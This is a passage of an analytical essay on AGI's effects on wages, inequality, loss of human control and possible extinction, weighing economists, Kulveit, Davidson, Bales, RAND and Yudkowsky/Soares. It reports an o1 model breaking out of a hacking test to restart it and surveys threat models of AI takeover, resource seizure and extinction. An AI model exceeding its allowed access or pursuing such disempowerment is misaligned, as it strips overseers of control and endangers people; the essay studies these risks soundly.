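Restrepo concedes that the withdrawal argument fails if something else is scarce, because the people in the AGI-free zone would have to bid against the AGI economy for it. Matthew Barnett bases the pessimistic case on this kind of scarcity in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Machines can multiply, but land and energy cannot multiply with them, so each extra worker, human or machine, has less to work with and adds less. Before the Industrial Revolution, the same process kept most people poor, but when wages fell below what people needed to survive, the workforce shrank until wages recovered. If a machine can do the same work using less energy than a human body, wages can fall below that level while the workforce, including machines, keeps growing.

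We can work out how strong this effect is from the version of Korinek and Suh's model that includes a fixed resource. Once machines can do everything, the wage is proportional to

T × N^(−s)

where T is the level of technology, N is the combined workforce of people and machines, and s is the share of income that goes to owners of the fixed resource. With s at 10 per cent, the figure in their illustration, a thousandfold increase in N halves wages. The share of world income paid for natural resources today is nearer 5 per cent, according to Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and with that figure the same increase cuts wages by 29 per cent. For wages to hold steady, technology has to improve each year by s times the growth rate of N. If the machine workforce grew by 30 per cent a year, that would be 1.5 per cent a year, which doesn't seem much to ask of an economy in which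 machines also do the research.

Fixed resources therefore put only weak downward pressure on wages at first, and Barnett expects that wages could hold up or even rise for many years after AGI. The case for an eventual fall is stronger, because technology cannot improve for ever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The share s would probably also rise above 5 per cent, and Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100 per cent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. The earlier date looks hard to justify from fixed resources alone, because it would need both very fast growth in machines and disappointing technology. Restrepo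 expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would delay the problem without removing it.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

Herbert Simon expected people to stay employed because of comparative advantage, which remains the most common reply to fears of mass unemployment. In the example of the lessons and contracts, the person gives up one contract for each lesson taught, while the AI system gives up five. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in teaching, and total output is higher if they do some of it.

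The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it determines who should do which task, not how much they are paid. If the rent of the AI system fell from $50 a day to $5, the person's day would be worth 50 cents, even though the comparative advantage would be the same. Epoch AI's article makes this objection, noting that someone willing to accept an arbitrarily low wage can always find a job. Nothing in the principle reserves a bottleneck task for people. When one trading partner is far larger, as the machines would be, it also produces the goods in which the smaller partner has the advantage, and its costs set the price of those goods.

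The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1966. For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. Railways destroyed the coach trade on the routes they served, and the number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and freight had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then tractors and lorries improved until they could do nearly everything a horse did, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States was 85 per cent below its peak. The price of hay had halved between 1910 and 1930, making horses cheaper to feed, but farmers still replaced them because their work was worth less than their keep.

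Leontief's warning was premature, and human wages did not fall the way demand for horses did. The comparison still refutes the argument that every future machine must create new work because earlier machines did. It also shows why fixed resources matter. Horses could not have kept working in a separate area without tractors, because they would have needed land on which a farmer with a tractor could earn more.

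Economists usually reply that people can use new technology and horses cannot, so a tractor makes a farm worker more productive. That difference has been decisive so far, but it would matter much less once machines could drive the tractors too. People can also own things, and that difference would survive AGI. Someone with shares in the companies that make the machines could live on the income even if their labor were no longer needed.

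### Work that customers want a human to do

Horses kept a few jobs, such as racing, in which the customer wants a horse, and humans may keep similar ones. Thompson and colleagues question Restrepo's definition of AGI on these grounds, arguing that no amount of compute could replace an athlete because spectators value human struggle and achievement. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls goods and services whose value depends on who provided them the "relational sector", and expects workers to move there as 40 per cent of the American workforce once moved off the farms. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas said that this work stays valuable because humans are naturally scarce.

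If this is right, the table of ceilings no longer applies. If people always spend 5 per cent of their income on services that only humans can sell, the labour share cannot fall below 5 per cent, however much compute there is, and wages rise with the economy. At 10³⁰ operations a second, a 5 per cent share is about 600 times the ceiling in Restrepo's model. But if people want only a fixed amount of human company and performance, their spending on it will not keep pace with income, and the labour share still goes to zero.

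Thompson and colleagues note that richer consumers spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. This is encouraging but weak evidence that people will keep wanting humans to do this work, since nobody has yet been able to choose a machine that does it better. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch. Probably few would, whereas chess audiences already prefer to watch people. Demand for human workers may last in sport and worship but be weak in medicine, and a sector like sport pays a few stars very well and most participants nothing.

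Governments could also reserve some jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic" if society keeps them for people even though machines could do them. In their simulation, if a planner holds back automation at the right moment, wages grow forever instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all it could have produced. Pressure to drop such a rule would grow, particularly if machine judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones.

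### Owners, dependants and people in want

All these disputes concern wages, which would be a minor part of total income if machines did nearly all the work. In the table's row for 10³⁰ operations a second, with a brain at 10¹⁶, total income is about 12,500 times total wages. With the same machines, output and wages, a person's income could vary widely depending on who owned the compute and how the income from it was taxed. If everyone owned an equal share, each person would receive about 12,500 times their wage. Someone who owned no compute would receive only the wage. If the state taxed the income from compute at 1 per cent and divided the proceeds equally, that person's income would rise to about 126 times the wage.

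Restrepo observes that even if land and energy are scarce, the combined income from wages and these resources would rise, and adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is right about total income, but ownership of land, shares and chips is far less equal than ownership of labour, since each person owns their own.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in housing, which contributes nothing to making robots. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income figure to about 0.75. The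 highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality between countries could also become entrenched, since poor countries have caught up mainly by putting their underused labour to work with imported machines.

For people to live as owners, capital would therefore have to be spread much more widely before or during the change, and people would have to hold on to it. Today a person who goes bankrupt can go back to work, but Trammell and Patel point out that a family that spent its capital in such a future could hardly ever recover, because no one in it could earn enough to start saving again.

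On paper, the economy could easily support people through transfers. Trammell and Patel also expect high taxes to lose one of their usual drawbacks, since they could no longer discourage people from working hard. But the taxes would be difficult to collect because owners can move capital abroad, and they could do so faster when it grew faster. If machines earned their owners 100 per cent a year, an investor who sent all new investment to a low-tax country would have twice as much there as at home within a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital would need worldwide coordination. Albrecht warns against introducing it too early, because while workers still depend on machines to be productive, a tax that reduces investment also reduces their pay. Transfers would also last only as long as people could still make the state pay them once the economy no longer needed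 them.

If wages fell below subsistence, people with neither capital nor transfers could not afford basic necessities. Barnett thinks most people would probably avoid this through investments, welfare or charity, but does not rule out that they could lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution. As machines multiplied, their use of land would drive up the price of farmland, so people could go hungry even in an economy richer than any before it.

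## When would humanity have lost control?

Shares and welfare payments could support people after machines had taken over paid work, but only for as long as people could make governments pay welfare and make courts protect shareholders' property. Loss of control would be harder to establish than loss of earnings, because no statistical office publishes a measure of control.

### What there is to lose

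Bales distinguishes two senses of "power". Power *over* people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. Power *to* act is capacity, which anyone can increase by acquiring money, machines or knowledge, and an increase need not leave anyone else worse off. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients benefit too. So people would not necessarily become powerless even if AI systems became enormously capable. Bales asks what else would have to be true for humans to suffer each of three losses: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

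AI systems might seek to dominate people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building rivals. The other two losses depend more on how broad the systems' goals are. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one share trade within the next minute has no use for the world's farmland. A system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could find a use for nearly anything and might treat even slight human interference as a cost. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require AI systems that are far more capable than people and pursue such open-ended goals without restraint. He finds the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative and considers the question unsettled.

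In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems fill the rest of the Milky Way with a civilisation of their own. Nobody needs to be poor or oppressed in this future, yet humanity is disenfranchised because it has a say in almost nothing that happens. Bales accepts that some people would not call this disempowerment.

Chin and colleagues define control as setting and achieving goals, so they would ask which goals the humans in that galaxy could still achieve. They also name four things that anyone in control must have. Suppose the people of a country want bread to stay affordable.

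- The country must be able to set that goal, and to revise it when circumstances change.
- It needs a working *control loop*, in which people sense what is happening to harvests and prices, decide what to do, intervene, and look again.
- It needs *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, such as a drought or a blocked port.
- The goals of the ministries and millers involved must be sufficiently *aligned* with each other and with the country's goal.

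Losing any of these can be enough to lose control. A parliament too divided to agree on a goal has no control over the price of bread, however good its officials are. A government also has no control if its statistics arrive a year late or come from a system that nobody can check. If grain traders act in milliseconds and the ministry meets once a week, the ministry lacks the variety of responses it needs. If millers earn more by selling grain for fuel, bread will run short even if everyone involved does their job well.

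None of these failures requires a superintelligence. Chin and colleagues argue that much less capable AI can cause people to lose some control, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. They also treat control as having levels, so a government could lose control of grain trading but keep control of the food supply. If they are right, there might be no particular day on which humanity loses control. The level that matters most for the species is probably the ability to notice that an arrangement is going badly and change it, because people who keep that ability can recover control they lose at lower levels.

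### Delegation, handover and loss

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it. People who hold this view often argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, it would be irrational to keep an AI from taking charge of preventing disasters once it has proved better at this than any person.

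Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. In a post reproduced at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that people should not give up self-determination even if autocrats made faster and better decisions, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished AI that runs the world from AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing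 a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, points out that Altman's comments resemble this position, so the two companies may disagree less than their slogans suggest.

Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single task, but less clear for many tasks together. Deciding whether one person gets a loan, bail, a tax audit or a hospital bed is a task. A society that gave every such decision to machines would have given them much of what government does to people, without ever voting for governance by AI. Amodei had told an interviewer in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, though Mills notes that he has also expected many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. We can't use the size or importance of a task to decide where to stop handing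 decisions to AI.

A better test is whether people could take the decision back. In *delegation* they keep a working means of doing so, while in a *handover* they knowingly give it up. People can also lose it without ever having chosen to, which is what most writers mean by losing control. But a king who abdicates loses his throne just as one deposed by rebels does. Humanity would likewise lose control on the day it irrevocably handed its future to machines, even if everyone had agreed, the machines ruled well and the handover was a good choice.

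People can also lose the means of taking a decision back if they go too long without using them. Suppose that for forty years nobody learned to drive and manufacturers stopped fitting steering wheels. People might still have the legal right to drive, but it would take them years to be able to use it. AI research may be heading the same way. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. Yet The Straits Times reports, citing the company's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. This is still delegation, since Anthropic's staff can stop the work, but the less of the code they write, the more they may need Claude's help to understand and change it.

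Competition could push owners in the same direction. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only his own views, the company's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any rival, including rivals whose staff work alongside AI. If people only slow the firm down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If this happened throughout the economy, humans would stop directing commerce, and markets might come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. Ball thinks many people in the industry quietly expect human primacy to end in some way like this, and he does not regard it as a positive vision.

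### If machines seized control

Most writers on loss of control have worried about a more sudden event, in which AI systems take power against people's will. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues from four premises that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100:

1. It is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by then.
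2. If it is possible, somebody will build it, because the incentives are strong and coordinating to stop is hard.
3. Some of these powerful systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals their designers did not intend, since alignment looks like a hard technical problem and many groups might build such systems.
4. Misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity, because doing so would help them achieve a large range of goals.

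The conclusion follows if "capable" means that an AI that tried would succeed. The argument's weakness is that all four premises have to be true. Someone who thought each one 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it falls to about 6 per cent, though even a 6 per cent chance of a permanent loss would be alarming. Dung also counts extinction as a form of disempowerment, so someone who accepts the whole argument still doesn't know whether to expect humanity to die out or to survive without power.

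Bales gives reasons to doubt the last premise. AI systems have reason to subdue people only while people are useful or dangerous to them. Weak systems could not subdue people, and vastly stronger ones would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. The motive may therefore exist only in a middle range of ability, which Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", though systems that improve steadily would pass through it at some point. Even then, force could be a poor strategy. Nations often trade for the benefits of each other's work because war is risky even for the winner, and if one AI attacked people, they could fight back with the help of AIs they still controlled.

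If an AI system with open-ended goals took the land and energy people live on, trade would not protect them. The system could ruin them without controlling them. Bales treats it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will have goals of this kind, and much of the case for expecting a seizure depends on the answer.

### How control could slip away

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control even if each AI system did what its owner asked. They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states, though imperfect, serve people much better than they might. Part of the reason is that people influence them explicitly, by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more. Institutions cannot run without human labour and thought, so an institution that ruins its people tends to ruin itself.

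Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers and hauliers reliably supply it to people in rich countries whom they will never meet, because those people have money to spend, mainly from doing useful work. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, so firms mostly make what people want. If wages disappeared, and AI systems also made more of the decisions about investment and purchasing, production would follow human wishes less closely. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would probably lose business to firms that did not.

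Culture here means beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to ideas, so an ideology hostile to people could in principle keep spreading without them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a cultural pattern suited to machines. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies then behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The episode is weak evidence for a culture run by machines, because people did most of the spreading and the harm was small.

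States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and human police sometimes refuse. Automated forces might never refuse, and they could detect unrest and stop it before it had any effect. The closest precedent that Kulveit and colleagues give is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. This precedent only partly supports their argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that shaped them. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state needed neither.

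Institutions can correct each other, as when governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can also corrupt each other. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Even a successful correction can move the weakness elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, the economy works for people only as long as the government does, and the government gains leverage over citizens who used to have leverage over it. Giving voters more power in response would make policy more sensitive to whatever an AI-dominated culture leads them to want.

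Disempowerment can be relative or absolute, and the two would look very different to the people living through them.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may be richer than ever, but AI systems direct a growing share of spending and investment. | Land, energy and other necessities cost more than people can pay. |
| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little influence, as with many Indigenous cultures in North America today. | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them. |
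| State | Elections continue and services work well, but politicians rely on AI to draft the law and tell them what it is. | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat, under rules they cannot understand. |

Relative disempowerment might look like success. Growth would be fast, crime would be low, and few people would have an obvious reason to object. But people would have no reliable way to prevent a shift to the outcomes in the right-hand column, which is why Kulveit and colleagues consider even the comfortable version dangerous.

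### Would the people at the top lose control too?

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. Wages might vanish, but the income from machines would go to their owners, who by default would be human. Even if AI systems were paid, competition among a growing number of them could push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated among a few people.

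Davidson also does not see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power if engineers had solved alignment. There are only dozens of them, and they could consult truthful AI advisers that would warn them beforehand. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes bargains easier to sustain. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

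Kulveit replied in the comments that people can keep formal power after they have lost real power. The predecessors of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collected money for kings who could decide how to spend it. The office still carries the king's title, but he no longer has much say. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution in the same way, while its nominal head signs the papers. If they obeyed the head personally instead, a republic would have become a personal dictatorship. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through war and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual slide. Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown, and later kings who gave way peacefully knew what had happened to those two.

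A co-author of the paper gave a different reason why leaders might give up control. Someone could accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a century and then left their domain to an AI. Those who accepted would gain an advantage in the meantime, which would put pressure on their rivals to do the same. Leaders could make such a deal knowingly if they cared little about what happened after the hundred years.

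Other replies argued that people who could not go back to work after losing their shares would need the state to protect their property more than workers do today. One commenter added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic has since listed its shares on the stock market, so at least one of those barriers was temporary.

Davidson's more basic objection is that handing decisions to AI may be a good thing. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI that knew more could get them more of what they want. This could even increase human control as Chin and colleagues define it, because people can achieve their goals without doing the work themselves. A patient who lets a surgeon operate usually has more control over their health than one who refuses. This is a good reason to delegate but a poor reason to give up the power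 to take decisions back. The patient can seek a second opinion or change surgeons, whereas people who could no longer overrule an aligned AI would have to hope that its makers had got everything right.

The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit uses the word for AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks such systems could still bring about gradual disempowerment, because each would serve a company or ministry and none would look after society as a whole. If AI were that well aligned, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about systems that seek power. Much of their disagreement is about how far AI systems that each serve their own organisation would together produce a civilisation people would choose, and nobody has had the chance to observe that.

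Davidson also argues that people could deal with the problem as it emerged. Once a coup by AI became apparent, it might be too late to respond, whereas a gradual loss of control would become visible over years, and people could study it with the help of powerful AI. But the process could damage the abilities they would need to respond. They might not recognise relative disempowerment as a problem while their incomes were rising, and they might not understand it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years nobody will know what is happening in finance, politics or science.

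After setting out these doubts, Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. More and more people come to believe that AI systems may pursue goals of their own, and anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert over 99 per cent of the value they create. Countries cannot agree to stop because they will not let each other's AI inspect their own. Davidson still thinks cultural change on that scale is unlikely. He also expects power to be in fewer hands, which would make an agreement easier to reach. That would protect humanity's control of its future, but most people would lose their share of that control.

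### Would people resist?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model feedback that speeds up the loss of control but not feedback that would slow it. They describe society sliding towards disempowerment without meaningful opposition, though people have usually resisted. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, as American screenwriters did when they won rules on the use of AI in 2023.

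Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form one group, opposed by another made up of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. He also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds, so disempowerment would probably not take the same form everywhere. Fear of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology exists, which he calls a "social singularity". A widely believed forecast of machine rule might even prevent it, by provoking people to stop the machines.

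Some of this resistance has already begun. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Many may have been thinking about electricity bills, since 77 per cent feared that data centres would raise them. Still, blocking data centres is one of the few direct ways ordinary people can slow AI down, whatever their reasons.

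Kulveit and colleagues have answers to Jedlička. They argue that because states compete, a country that held AI back might keep its people in charge at home but become too poor or too weak to resist a rival that had not. They also expect automated security forces to make protest ineffective. Some of the history also counts against Jedlička. He admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the textile and farm machines did spread. He also grants that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people might lose control permanently even if they lived at peace with AI.

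His objection therefore weakens the claim that the slide would be smooth more than the claim that people could end up disempowered. It also makes the timing of resistance important, because a general strike can stop an economy that runs on human labour but would barely affect one that doesn't. People who objected early would have much more leverage than people who waited until the loss was obvious, but they would find it harder to convince others that there was something to resist.

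### Dependants and subjects

If humanity lost control, people might become prosperous dependants. Mills reports that Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors". In Ball's most hopeful outcome, machines that held people in high regard would share the wealth they produced. People could live long and pleasant lives this way, but they would depend on the machines' goodwill and have nobody to appeal to if it changed. Bales describes a more secure arrangement, in which humans keep weapons so destructive that even selfish machines decide Earth is not worth the risk. People would then still have some control, at least over their own planet.

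If people became neglected dependants, the machines around them would use the world for other purposes, without any hostility towards them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that markets could stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need, because people would account for so little of the demand. Machines would do mental work cheaply, so entertainment might be excellent and nearly free while food became hard to afford. Kulveit and colleagues compare the people in this economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence. People might even be worse off than the cattle, because farmers feed cattle in order to sell them, and nobody would have a similar reason to feed people whose work was worthless. Whether people would eventually die out in those conditions is a separate question.

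A few humans might also rule everyone else through machines. In *These Parchment Barriers*, published in August 2026, Ball argues that political power has always depended on the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. The philosopher David Hume observed that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. With autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres, a state might no longer need anyone's cooperation. Davidson considers an extreme concentration of power much more likely than every human losing power if AI is aligned.

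Humans would still control such a regime, because they would choose its goals. Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity* that sets goals from the *system* it uses to achieve them, and here the rulers would be the entity and the machines the system. Under Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, too, humans would remain in control, as they would under any human dictator. For most people, though, the regime could feel exactly like rule by machines, because machines would police the streets, judge applications and collect the taxes, and voting would change nothing.

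Better alignment would not free anyone from this regime, because the machines would already be obeying their rulers. Opponents would have to persuade the rulers, divide them or take the machines from them. The regime could still turn into machine rule later, if the rulers came to approve whatever their machine advisers proposed, as modern British monarchs approve laws. It could also do so when the last ruler died, if the machines went on carrying out that person's instructions. Bales remarks that when AI systems carry out a human plan in our absence, humanity is in a sense still directing civilisation. By Chin and colleagues' standard, humanity would not be in control, because an entity in control must be able to change its goals and a dead ruler cannot do that.

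## Would humans who had lost control also die out?

Conquered peoples have often survived, and survivors of plagues and wars have gone on to have children. People could also live on under machine rule, or after machines had wrecked their civilisation. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the last scattered communities or stop them from having children, and showing that humans would lose control isn't enough.

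In September 2026, after Anthropic researchers said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described two broad paths that worry experts. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Either could kill billions of people and still leave some alive.

### Could machines kill everyone?

RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of this question in May 2025. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team's leader, Michael Vermeer, explains that they asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

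They found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

The RAND team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who kept its machinery running had died. RAND could neither show that a pandemic was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

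Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

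On any of these routes, AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. AI's need for maintainers gives people some protection today, because an AI that killed the staff of its power stations would soon lose its electricity. That protection would disappear once robots could do all the essential work.

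RAND considered the routes mostly one at a time, though its report acknowledges that an attacker could combine them and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Past disasters may be a poor guide to that risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans had they happened now.

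In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such dangers, replies that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. Counting the soldiers who had already died in the fighting would not change the point much. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

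This weakens RAND's conclusion, because hunting down isolated communities is much easier for a ruler with centuries to spare than for an attacker during a collapse. But the reply includes no method that RAND missed, and no reason why a ruler who had already won would want everyone dead.

Vermeer's team thought human extinction would have to be intentional. That is convincing for an engineered pandemic, which takes a lot of planning. But people have unintentionally driven many animal species to extinction by taking their habitat.

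### Why machines might do it without hatred

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *Resources for Chapter 5*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the argument's two central points: an AI could reach nearly any goal more efficiently without humans, and it probably would not care about people at all.

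Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, asks what an AI completely indifferent to people would do. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy, and living things contain energy. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That seems about right for land, but it means the whole living world holds only as much energy as a week or two of sunlight. The Sun emits that much energy in about a twentieth of a millisecond. Soares answers that an indifferent AI could take both the Sun's energy and the energy in living things.

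The AI could also kill people by blocking the Earth's sunlight. A *Dyson sphere* is an imagined shell of solar collectors around a star. If machines built one around the Sun, the Earth would freeze unless they left a gap for it, which would lose them about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sunlight. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would refuse a stranger unless he wanted to give the money. People could not buy their sunlight back by working either, because the machines could do more with it themselves.

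Soares adds a motive for killing humans that has nothing to do with resources. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Soares thinks the first would find it easier to kill them than to watch them all forever.

One objection is that machines might have goals they could meet with much less than a whole star. Yudkowsky replies that companies would replace an AI that did very little, since they profit from systems that persist with hard problems, and that even a lazy AI might build an industrious one to do its work. As evidence of persistence, he cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model faced a hacking challenge that had failed to start. The model found a way into the surrounding system and restarted the challenge so that it printed the answer. The test is good evidence that training produces persistence, but o1's task had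 a definite end, so the test is weak evidence about whether future systems will have goals that no amount of energy could satisfy.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

A human body uses about 100 watts, so feeding 8 billion people takes about 8 × 10¹¹ watts, or 0.8 terawatts. Yudkowsky gives the same figure. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so feeding everyone takes roughly two parts in 10¹⁵ of its output. Crops turn only a small part of the sunlight that reaches them into food, but even if feeding everyone took a thousand times as much energy, that would be only two parts in a trillion.

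The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the larger loss would come from delay. Machines that avoided ruining the Earth would expand more slowly, and the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies out of reach in the meantime. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. If the resources within reach dwindle over roughly 10 billion years, a month's delay loses about one part in 120 billion of them. This falls within his own estimate of one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

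Christiano argues that if keeping humans alive took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a very slight preference for doing so would decide the matter. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting landscapes, sparing animals and honouring gods that most of the people paying don't believe in. An AI's preferences would come from a messy training process in which people were prominent, so he thinks it would be hard to be confident that it would not care about them at all.

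Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written papers with Bostrom, agreed with Christiano almost entirely and answered the point about rivals. He argued that machines could assign several superintelligent police to every person, which would not take many resources compared with keeping those people alive. The same police could run the places where people lived. If Shulman is right, a secure machine civilisation would have little to gain from killing humans.

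Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. They argue that an AI would still have to want to spare them, and that it is unlikely to want this in the right way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's supplement, describes an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". Such an AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, store people's minds in a computer to save space, or count worms as people and build a paradise for them.

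*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* compares how an AI might preserve humans with how people treat other species. People protect pandas while the giant earwig dies out, and many would alter parasitic wasps so that their young no longer ate living animals from the inside. The paper suggests that an AI that wanted to preserve us might similarly remove loneliness or music from human nature.

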